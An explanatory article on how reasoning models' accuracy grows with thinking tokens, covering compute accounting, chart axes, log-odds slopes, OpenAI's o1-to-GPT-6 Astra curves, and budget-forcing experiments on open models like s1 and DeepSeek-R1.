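# How the accuracy of reasoning models grows with thinking tokens, and what that is worth in training compute

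## What does a curve of accuracy against thinking tokens measure?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and published the model and an account of its training. These models score far above their predecessors on mathematics and science tests, and tend to score higher still when they write more before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with a chart in which accuracy rises steadily with the computation spent on each question. Many similar charts have followed, and readers use them to judge how much a longer chain of thought helps and whether it can replace a larger training run. That judgement depends a good deal on what each axis measures and what stayed fixed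 from point to point.

### From base model to reasoning model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text has more tokens than words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model produces one token at a time, and each depends on everything before it. A chain of thought is a stretch of tokens in which the model works through a problem, and thinking tokens are the ones that come before the final answer. The model can still use a partial result from token 500 when it reaches token 5,000, which is why a longer chain of thought can help.

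A base model, which has only practised predicting the next token of existing text, can already do a little of this. Reinforcement learning extends it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how. DeepSeek took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result or coding problems with test cases. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the required format, and nothing graded the reasoning in between. The algorithm then compared each attempt with its group:

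advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

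The model's responses grew longer over 10,400 training steps, although DeepSeek did not instruct it to write at length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. This stage produced R1-Zero. R1 went through further rounds of training on selected examples and more reinforcement learning.

Four tests come up again and again in the published curves:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999.
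- MATH is a collection of high-school competition problems of varying difficulty, and most researchers use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the field scored 69.7%.
- ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that its makers designed to be very simple for people and out of reach for the language models of the time.

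"AIME" refers to different sets of problems in different papers. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it means the 30 problems set in 2024, so each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026), it means 1,011 problems from 1983 to 2024.

### What a thinking token costs

Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. Many models use only some of their parameters on any given token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion, so each token takes about 74 billion FLOP. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, or about 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP.

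Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, because it adds a backward pass that takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by this rule took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to generate some five billion answers of average length. DeepSeek only had to do this training once, while whoever runs the model uses inference compute on every question.

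The 2N rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the extra arithmetic per token at 4 × layers × heads × head dimension × context length. This amount rises with the token's position in the text, so the total for a chain grows with the square of its length.

Llama 3 405B, a model from Meta, is not a reasoning model, but it is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) lists 126 layers and a width of 16,384 (heads times head dimension). Computation with the parameters takes 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token at any position. Attention takes about 8.3 million FLOP more for every token already in the context, so it adds a tenth to the computation at token 10,000 and matches the parameters' share near token 98,000.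 Summed over the chain, 10,000 thinking tokens take 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP and 100,000 take 1.2 × 10^17, so ten times the tokens needs about 14 times the computation. Over a chain of a million tokens, attention takes five times as much computation as the parameters.

The crossover point depends on the model's size and attention design. *InftyThink* (2025) finds that the quadratic part dominates in small models, but in larger ones only at extreme lengths. By Erdil's account, DeepSeek-V3 uses a form of attention that saves memory but requires four times the arithmetic. R1 has the same architecture, so the 6.5 × 10^14 above is a lower bound. Kaplan and colleagues could drop the attention term because their contexts were 1,024 tokens long, but doing so is no longer safe for chains of tens of thousands of tokens.

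### Four horizontal axes

The horizontal axis of a published curve shows tokens per attempt, number of attempts, FLOP or dollars. The table again uses the dimensions of Llama 3 405B and compares three ways of running the model, assuming a flat price of $10 per million tokens.

| Run | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | FLOP | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short chain | 10,000 | 1 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 0.10 |
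| One long chain | 100,000 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.00 |
| Ten short chains | 10,000 | 10 | 8.5 × 10^16 | 1.00 |

When accuracy is plotted against tokens per attempt, the ten short chains have the same horizontal position as the single short one, so any accuracy they add appears to take no extra compute. If the axis counts attempts instead, the same is true of the long chain, because it is also one attempt. The long chain and the ten short ones cost the same in dollars but differ by a factor of 1.4 in FLOP.

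Changing the axis can also change the ranking in real comparisons. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of faults in real software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the faults with five attempts at each, while GPT-4o solved 24.0% with one. The DeepSeek model needed five times as many attempts but cost less, at $10.80 for the whole benchmark against $39 for GPT-4o. The paper also replotted results for two sizes of Llama 3 against FLOP. For a fixed amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter model always solved more MATH problems than the 70-billion one, but the larger model nearly always solved more of a set of programming-contest problems.

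Each of the four measures has limitations. Tokens are easy to count, but a token takes different amounts of computation in different models. FLOP is the natural unit for comparing with training, though Brown and colleagues call it crude because it ignores how efficiently the hardware runs. For example, many parallel attempts at one question can share work that a single long chain cannot. Dollars measure what the user pays, which includes the seller's margin and changes with the market.

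### Three vertical axes

The score on the vertical axis varies as well. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. DeepSeek estimated it on AIME by running each problem 64 times and averaging, since one pass over 30 problems is mostly noise at the scale of a few points. Majority vote, which papers also call consensus or cons@64, takes the most common of 64 answers and grades only that. Coverage, or pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. With n attempts on record, c of them correct, Brown and colleagues estimate it for each problem as

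pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to pick k wrong attempts) / (number of ways to pick any k attempts)

and average over the problems.

On AIME 2024, R1 scores 79.8% by pass@1 and 86.7% (26 of 30 problems) by majority vote over 64 attempts. It scores 90.0% (27 problems) by coverage, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the 64 attempts is correct.

That gap is small, but it can be large. A problem that a model solves one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but a vote will still get it wrong if some mistaken answer turns up more often. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The best accuracy they could get by voting or by letting another model pick the answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Users can achieve the coverage score where a program can check each attempt, as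 with code that has tests. Elsewhere it is an upper bound that they cannot reach, and a coverage curve should not be treated as equivalent to a pass@1 curve.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Nearly all these charts use a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances multiply compute by the same factor. A straight line then means logarithmic scaling, where every doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such a line looks more impressive than it is, because constant gains require exponentially more compute. If each doubling adds ten points, going from 20% to 80% takes six doublings, or 64 times the compute.

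Three more doublings would take the score to 110%, so the line has to bend. It also has to bend at the bottom, since no score falls below zero. The straight-looking part is the middle of an S-curve, which Forethought puts at roughly 20% to 80%. In that range, an idealised S-curve (the logistic function) departs from a straight line by less than two points, which is less than one AIME problem is worth. A line that fits well there is therefore poor evidence about what happens above 80%.

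A logistic S-curve becomes a straight line when accuracy is converted to log-odds. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 20% the ratio is 0.25 and the log-odds are −1.39; at 80% the ratio is 4 and the log-odds are +1.39, a gain of 2.77. Gains near the ceiling count for more on this scale: moving from 97% to 99% adds 1.12, about as much as moving from 50% to 75%. Forecasts are also more cautious. If the gain of 2.77 is spread evenly over six doublings of thinking tokens, each doubling adds 0.46, so the next two after 80% bring accuracy to 86% and 91%, whereas a straight line in accuracy would give 90% and 100%.

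The conversion assumes that the curve is logistic and runs from 0% to 100%. But guessing yields about 25% on a four-way multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond, and errors in the answer key can keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Brown and colleagues fitted their coverage curves with an exponentiated power law instead, and even that did not fit some of them. Log-odds are a convenient convention, and the choice of convention matters more the further a score is from the middle of the range.

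### Which curve shows the return to thinking longer?

Even with both axes settled, researchers plot accuracy against length in three quite different situations.

One way to draw the curve is to sort finished answers by length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so long answers come mostly from hard questions, which models get wrong more often. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits R1's answers on MATH-500 into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaks at 93.3% in a group of fairly short answers and falls to 44.4% in the longest group. For QwQ and Qwen3, two other reasoning models, the same plot is nearly flat. R1's plot doesn't show whether stopping sooner would have helped on the questions in the longest group, because nobody tried stopping it.

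Comparing several answers to the same question removes most of the effect of difficulty, but it still does not show how longer thinking affects accuracy. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) makes this comparison and finds that shorter chains are generally more accurate, most clearly on harder mathematics. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly on questions the model solves some of the time. On those questions, accuracy is highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers. The model solves easy questions and fails the hardest ones at almost any length. In both analyses, the length depends on how the attempt went. A chain that reaches the right idea early ends early, and one that goes wrong keeps going, so length is partly a symptom of failure. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) questions whether the length of a chain tracks the difficulty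 of the problem.

Accuracy and response length can also rise together during training. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain of 2.95 in log-odds, while its responses lengthened. The gain may not all come from length, because the weights changed at every step and the later model may well use each token better than the earlier one did. At step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. This suggests that room to write mattered, but it doesn't show how accurate the final model would be if it had to write less.

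An experiment isolates the effect of longer thinking only if it keeps the model and problems fixed and varies just the token budget. Muennighoff and colleagues do this by inserting the end-of-thinking marker when the model reaches a limit, or by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait" so that the model continues. They summarise the result as the average gain in accuracy per additional token. If accuracy grows logarithmically with tokens, this figure depends heavily on the range tested. At ten points per doubling, the gain is ten points per thousand tokens between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but 1.25 between 8,000 and 16,000. Slopes from two papers are therefore comparable only if their budgets overlap.

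The shape of a budget curve also depends on both the model and the benchmark. Suppose a model always solves 40 of a test's 100 questions, never solves 30 and sometimes solves the rest. If thinking longer affects only that last group, the score stays between 40% and 70% at any budget. A test with more of these borderline questions would give the same model a steeper curve. Any compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement, therefore depends on the benchmark too.

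## What did OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 curves show?

OpenAI introduced o1 with a two-panel chart that plots pass@1 on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. The left panel shows the effect of compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the right panel shows the effect of compute spent thinking about each problem. OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes.

### The slope of the o1 curve

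The logarithmic axes in OpenAI's chart have no numbers, but readers can measure their width from the tick marks, which bunch up towards each power of ten in a pattern that repeats with every tenfold increase. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford puts the width of each panel at almost exactly a factor of 100. He also reproduces a later version of the chart, to which OpenAI added relative numbers that confirm this. Over that range, accuracy in the right-hand panel climbs from roughly 20% to roughly 80%.

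That is 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, or about nine for every doubling. In log-odds, the gain is 2.77 over two tenfold steps, so the slope is about 1.39 per tenfold increase. Since 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. If C₀ is the compute at the left edge of the panel and p is accuracy, then

p / (1 − p) = 0.25 × (C / C₀)^0.6

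At ten times C₀ the odds are even, and at a hundred times they are four to one.

The second decimal place of that slope is unreliable because both ends of the curve were read off a plot. A curve from 22% to 78% would have a slope of 1.27. OpenAI also reports that o1 averaged 74.4% on AIME at what it calls the maximal test-time compute setting. This is several points below the top of the panel, and the launch post does not explain the difference. With 74.4% as the upper end, the slope would be 1.23. A reasonable estimate is between 1.2 and 1.4, and the 1.39 figure, which uses convenient round endpoints, is at the top of that range.

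The post also does not say how OpenAI varied test-time compute. Pass@1 on the vertical axis suggests one chain of thought per answer, made longer or shorter. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the model within a day of its release and guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it might also search or backtrack over its reasoning tokens. If the compute axis counts FLOP, 100 times the compute produces fewer than 100 times the tokens because of attention, so the slope per tenfold increase in tokens would be somewhat steeper than 1.39.

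Ord also finds about the same slope in a curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on a different set of AIME problems. He finds it again on the ARC-AGI leaderboard of October 2025, where several families of OpenAI models appear at more than one thinking length. He calls a climb from 20% to 80% accuracy for 100 times the compute "pretty common", especially on tests that depend heavily on reasoning, but notes that some combinations of model and test level off below 80% or rise at a different rate, often a slower one. He made the ARC-AGI comparison by drawing a line of the required slope over the published chart, so it shows only that the slopes are roughly similar.

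### Many answers instead of longer ones

The launch post also includes results for another way of using more compute, running the model many times on each problem and combining the answers. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on AIME 2024. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 83%. OpenAI reached 93% by ranking 1,000 attempts per problem with a model trained to score answers.

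Voting added about five percentage points per tenfold increase in compute and re-ranking about six, compared with 30 for longer thinking. Voting and re-ranking started at 74%, which left them less room to gain percentage points, so the table below uses log-odds. The post's appendix also gives voting results for two weaker models, GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) and o1-preview (the first version of o1 that OpenAI released).

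| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 | Log-odds gained per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 0.23 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 0.27 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 0.30 |

The three models start from very different scores, but the slope for voting is similar in each, at between about a sixth and a little over a fifth of the slope for longer thinking. So o1's high starting score is unlikely to explain why voting looks weak. Each figure is an average over the range from 1 to 64 attempts. The result of a vote stops changing once the most common answer is clear, so the first few attempts probably bring most of the gain and the later ones very little. On GPQA Diamond, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% with one attempt to 78.0%.

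Re-ranking 1,000 samples comes to about 0.5 per tenfold increase, not counting the compute used by the scoring function. If the line in the o1 panel continued above 80%, thinking for about 2.5 times as long would match the vote of 64, and thinking for about 12 times as long would match the 1,000 re-ranked samples, but the panel has no points there to confirm this. The calculation leaves out that sampled attempts can run in parallel, so the user waits no longer than for one.

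Extra attempts help much more when something can check them. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further on programming. OpenAI entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem that human contestants have. The system generated many candidate programs and chose 50 of them by running test cases and applying a learned scorer. It scored 213 points, while a random choice of 50 would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection by the system, the score was 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's grader did the selecting in that case, so the score measures coverage, which is whether any of the attempts succeeds. The paper also includes a figure in which both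 more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute improve results on competition mathematics.

Repeated sampling also produces straight lines on a logarithmic axis. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, over four orders of magnitude. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, solved 15.9% of the software faults in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The gain averaged 0.80 in log-odds per tenfold increase in attempts, although the slope was steeper over the first five attempts than over the rest. ARC Prize describes a similar line from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, kept those that reproduced the worked examples, and reached 43%. ARC Prize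 says accuracy will rise with the logarithm of compute in any search that has a reliable checker.

The straightness of the o1 line is therefore not evidence of sophisticated reasoning. In a Forethought article on charts of this kind, Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he finds little evidence for this in the data OpenAI had shared. The slopes add a little evidence, since on the same test and with the same model, a tenfold increase in thinking raised accuracy between four and five times as much as a tenfold increase in votes. But brute force in Ord's sense means trying many times and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI did not publish o1's coverage on AIME, which is the share of problems solved this way. The re-ranking result shows only that coverage at 1,000 attempts was at least 93%.

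### Left, steeper or higher

A developer can improve on a model's accuracy curve in several ways, and a single benchmark score does not distinguish between them. On the public ARC-AGI puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3. ARC Prize concluded that no single score objectively describes a system that can use a variable amount of compute.

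The curve can shift to the left, so that the new model reaches every score with the same fraction of the old model's compute. It can also become steeper, so that the saving grows as the score rises. The table starts from a curve with o1's slope and lists the compute needed to reach four scores, as multiples of what the old model needs to reach 20%.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
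| o1's slope | 1 | 10 | 100 | 385 |
| Same slope, moved left by a factor of 3 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 33 | 128 |
| Twice the slope from the same start | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 20 |

A model whose accuracy levels off at 40% won't reach 50% however many thinking tokens it uses, so a successor that levels off at 80% solves problems that the earlier model could not.

In Forethought's article, Ord ranks a leftward shift of the curve lowest among improvements. Dividing exponentially growing costs by a constant still leaves them growing exponentially, and he doesn't think people usually regard that as great progress. His example of a better improvement is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot change its decision. It halves the exponent in the amount of computation the search needs, which would double the slope on one of these charts. He also points to a chart from METR,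 an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which plots performance on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human experts' curve is visibly steeper than those of o1-preview and several Claude models.

His ranking makes sense for someone asking whether a method will ever reach very hard problems. A user with a fixed budget may disagree, because repeated leftward shifts of the curve multiply. Three shifts by a factor of 3 make a factor of 27. On a curve with o1's slope, that raises the log-odds of a correct answer by almost 2, enough to lift accuracy from 20% to about 65% on the same budget.

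Ord complained that the early charts showed old and new models with no overlap in compute, so readers could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from giving the old one more compute. When OpenAI first showed results for o3, on ARC-AGI in December 2024, no run of o3 used the same compute as any run of o1. Ord thought that o3 probably was better for its cost, but that the published points were only weak evidence of it. He asked developers to plot old and new models over at least some of the same compute range, and ideally to add curves for brute-force sampling and for people.

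### From o1 to o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI's next charts plot o1 and o3 over overlapping ranges of cost, on the 2025 AIME and on GPQA. They appeared in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025), published with the release of o3 in April 2025. OpenAI says that o3's frontier on AIME "strictly improves" on o1's, so o3 was more accurate at every cost that both models covered. Ord measured the horizontal distance between the two trends and found that o3 reached the same scores at about a third of the cost.

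Ord describes this as a comparison of tokens, but OpenAI headed the charts "Cost vs performance". If the axis is in dollars, the gap includes any difference in the price per token, so the saving in tokens could be smaller or larger than threefold. A single factor also describes the gap well only if the two curves are roughly parallel, as Ord takes them to be. If they are, o3's curve is further left than o1's, with little change in slope.

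The pattern repeated in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI published charts of GPT-5 and o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software bugs, and Ord found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on both. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that GPT-5 does better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens on tasks that include visual reasoning, coding and graduate-level science. This means o3 used two to five times as many tokens, a range that includes Ord's estimate.

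OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports what looks like a much smaller gain. With both models at high effort, GPT-5 solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified and o3 solved 69.1%, and GPT-5 used only 22% fewer output tokens. But the 22% doesn't account for GPT-5's higher score. To match that score, o3 would have to gain 0.29 in log-odds, which would take 1.6 times the tokens at the slope of o1's AIME curve. Combined with the 22% saving, that means o3 would need about twice as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same accuracy. If the slope on SWE-bench is nearer 0.8 in log-odds per tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about three times as many. So the 22% and Ord's threefold gap can both be right. The comparison is also not quite even, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking, and the same prompt had not helped o3.

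When a curve as steep as o1's moves left by a factor of three, accuracy at a fixed number of tokens rises by 0.66 in log-odds. A model that scored 50% would score 66% after one such move and 79% after two. Together, the two moves cut the tokens needed for a given accuracy by a factor of nine in the eleven months between the announcements of o1 and GPT-5. Forethought's article cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of 3 each year. But the ninefold cut also reflects more training compute, since OpenAI put an additional order of magnitude into o3's reinforcement learning, and Ord supposes that GPT-5 received another.

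None of these charts is good evidence of a steeper slope, and the tests leave little room to detect a higher ceiling. OpenAI reports that, at high effort, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 and o3 scored 88.9%. GPT-5 is within six points of a perfect score, so it may have reached the test's limit before its own.

### Effort settings and the models of 2026

When o1 launched, users could not adjust its amount of thinking. OpenAI had fixed the amount, as ARC Prize complained, and did not disclose where it lay on the curve. Later models came with effort settings. According to OpenAI, the smaller o3-mini at medium effort matched o1 on AIME and GPQA and answered faster. GPT-5 offered developers minimal, low, medium and high effort. An effort setting is a looser control than a token budget, because the model still determines how much it writes on each question. Plotting a curve from scores at different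 settings therefore also requires the number of tokens each setting used.

Some of those numbers exist for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that runs its own tests of models, measured token use over its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. High effort used 23 times as many tokens as minimal effort. A slope of 1.39 would turn that into a gain of 1.89 in log-odds, enough to go from 30% to 74%. Artificial Analysis found a substantial gain from minimal to high effort, with a smaller gain between medium and high. This may mean that the curve was flattening, or only that high effort used modestly more tokens than medium, in which case a straight line would also show a small gain.

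A combined index also averages tests that respond very differently to extra thinking. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5, raising effort above the low setting added little on relatively simple retrieval from long documents, but quite a few points on CharXiv Reasoning, which tests reasoning about scientific charts. Because an index averages flat curves with steep ones, it will usually rise more slowly than a test like AIME.

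Developers can run GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, at five effort settings: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The tables in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, give only the highest score the model reached on each test at any setting. Readers therefore can't tell how accuracy changes with effort, or which setting produced the best score, which may not have come from the most thinking.

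The figures in the announcement suggest that the curve moved left again. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Sol took about 1.9 times as long and scored lower, so the ratio of times at equal scores should be larger still. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and Sol 30.3%, and Astra used substantially fewer output tokens. OpenAI also says that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, which it gives as part of the reason the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* records 54.3 million output tokens for a run of the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, about a quarter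 below the median for models in a similar price tier.

Minutes and tokens are imperfect measures of compute. Simulated time per task depends on how fast the hardware produces tokens, and the announcement doesn't include the compute Astra uses per token. A million output tokens cost $10 with GPT-5 at its launch and $50 with Astra, so the user pays less for Astra's output only if it finishes a task with less than a fifth of the tokens GPT-5 needs.

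These figures don't show whether o1's slope has held for Astra, or what the slopes of Anthropic's and Google's current models are. The tests that first revealed the slope are now of little use for checking it. In OpenAI's comparison, six current models from the three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a spread of about seven questions out of 198. On ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the puzzles, the listed scores are 97.5% or more. When scores are this close to 100%, errors in the answer key can easily outweigh the differences between them.

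On harder tests, Astra still scores near the middle of the range, with 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. Its scores at all five effort settings on either test, with the tokens used at each, would be enough to calculate a slope to compare with o1's. Without those figures, the most recent evidence that a tenfold increase in thinking still multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four is Ord's reading of the October 2025 ARC-AGI leaderboard, which predates Astra by almost a year.

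## What do DeepSeek-R1 and other open models show when thinking length is controlled?

OpenAI's charts don't show how it set the length of each chain of thought. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, or one of the many smaller open models that followed it, and control the length directly by stopping the model after 1,000 tokens or pushing it past 20,000, then count the tokens it generates. Researchers have done this repeatedly since early 2025, and the resulting curve of accuracy against thinking tokens depends heavily on how they set the length.

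### How many tokens R1 uses

DeepSeek's own evidence comes from runs in which it didn't control thinking length. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose. *DeepSeek-R1* plots both trends, but the lengths are from the training questions, so the plots don't show how many tokens R1-Zero used on the AIME problems.

DeepSeek tested the finished R1 on 366 problems it collected from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 output tokens. The gap is 1.60 in log-odds for 12.4 times the tokens, or 1.46 per tenfold increase, which is very close to the slope of o1's curve. This doesn't confirm that slope, because the two results come from different companies' models, and the gap reflects every other difference in how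 they were built as well as the effect of length.

DeepSeek also took a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem. This used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used for a single answer, but hardly raised the score. Voting did help R1 itself. A vote over 64 answers raised its AIME 2024 score to 86.7%, a gain of 0.28 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, which is about what o1 gained from voting. R1-Zero started slightly lower and reached the same 86.7% with only 16 answers, as expected if the first few votes bring most of the gain.

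DeepSeek presents R1's longer chains of thought on harder problems as test-time scaling, in a figure that plots tokens, from under 7,000 to over 18,000, against problem difficulty. Difficulty is measured by pass@1, so the figure has the same flaw as a plot of finished answers sorted by length. A user can estimate from it how many tokens R1 is likely to use on a problem of a given difficulty. But because R1 was left to stop on its own, the figure doesn't show how it would score with 9,000 or 36,000 tokens on a problem where it normally uses 18,000.

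### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest method that would reproduce o1's curve. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and did no reinforcement learning of their own. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes long chains of thought, whose length they control with a technique they call budget forcing.

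To shorten the thinking, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker at the limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has worked out so far. To lengthen it, the software replaces the model's own end-of-thinking marker with "Wait", and the model continues, often by checking what it has just written. The software can do this any number of times. In one example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop, but after the inserted "Wait" it recounts and finds three.

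Muennighoff and colleagues plot accuracy against average thinking tokens on three tests, and accuracy rises on all three. It rises most on AIME 2024, from close to zero at the shortest budgets to 56.7%. On MATH-500, it starts much higher, because many of the problems need little thinking, and levels off at 93%. On GPQA Diamond, it covers a narrower range and ends just under 60%.

Most points on each curve come from cutting the thinking short. When it stops on its own, s1 scores 50.0% on AIME, and only the last three points on that curve come from adding "Wait" two, four and six times. The gain flattens out by the sixth. Adding "Wait" twice raised GPQA Diamond from 57.6% to 59.6%, a difference of four questions, and left MATH-500 unchanged. The word itself seems to matter a little. When the researchers suppressed the end-of-thinking marker twice without adding anything, MATH-500 fell to 90.2%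 and GPQA Diamond to 55.1%.

On AIME, the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is two problems out of 30. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, give a rule for how far such scores move by chance. With Q problems, k runs of each and an average accuracy of p,

variance of the score ≈ p(1 − p) / (Q × k)

For a single run over 30 problems at 50% accuracy, the standard deviation is nine percentage points. This estimate somewhat overstates the noise because it treats every problem as equally hard and because s1 always picked the most likely token, with no random sampling. Still, a slightly different prompt could easily change the result on two problems. *The Markovian Thinker* averages at least 128 runs per problem to reduce this noise.

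*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), which is about when software can safely stop a model early, cites s1's two-problem gain as evidence that a model may give a finished answer before its reasoning is complete. That is a reasonable reading of those two problems, but for most of the other 28, the extra thinking didn't change whether the answer was right.

Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled length without interfering with any chain, by sampling answers from s1 repeatedly until one fit the budget. This time accuracy fell as the budget grew. Chains that happen to be short are mostly ones that were on the right track from the start, so a tight budget selects the good attempts. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall with the budget for the same model on the same test, depending on how the experimenter obtains the short chains.

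### How much of the curve comes from cutting answers short?

Wu (2025) argues in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that the rising part of the s1 curve comes mainly from cutting the model's thinking short. A model that would have written 6,000 tokens but has to answer after 1,000 will often be wrong. Raising the limit cuts fewer responses short, so accuracy grows with compute, but it never exceeds what the model achieves when it stops on its own.

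A simple model shows how good such a curve can look. Suppose a model solves a share A of the problems when nobody limits it, and each solution needs some number of tokens. If the model always fails when the limit falls short of that number, then

accuracy at budget B = A × (share of solutions that fit within B tokens)

Suppose A is 50% and solution lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 500 and 8,000 tokens. Accuracy then rises by 12.5 points with each doubling of the budget until it levels off at 8,000 tokens. This steady rise reflects only the spread of solution lengths. Any system that takes longer on some problems than others would produce a similar rising curve, whether or not it could make use of additional thinking time.

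Wu tested this by applying the same treatment to non-reasoning models. He capped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, the 72-billion-parameter version at four limits over the same range, and DeepSeek-V3 at four limits from 512 to 4,096. For s1 he used the published outputs at 500 to 8,000 tokens. He chose the highest limit for each model so that fewer than one answer in ten would exceed it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose with the limit for all four models. The two Qwen models started to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. s1 could sometimes lose two-thirds of its output and still answer correctly, because its chains contain a lot of repetition and checking.

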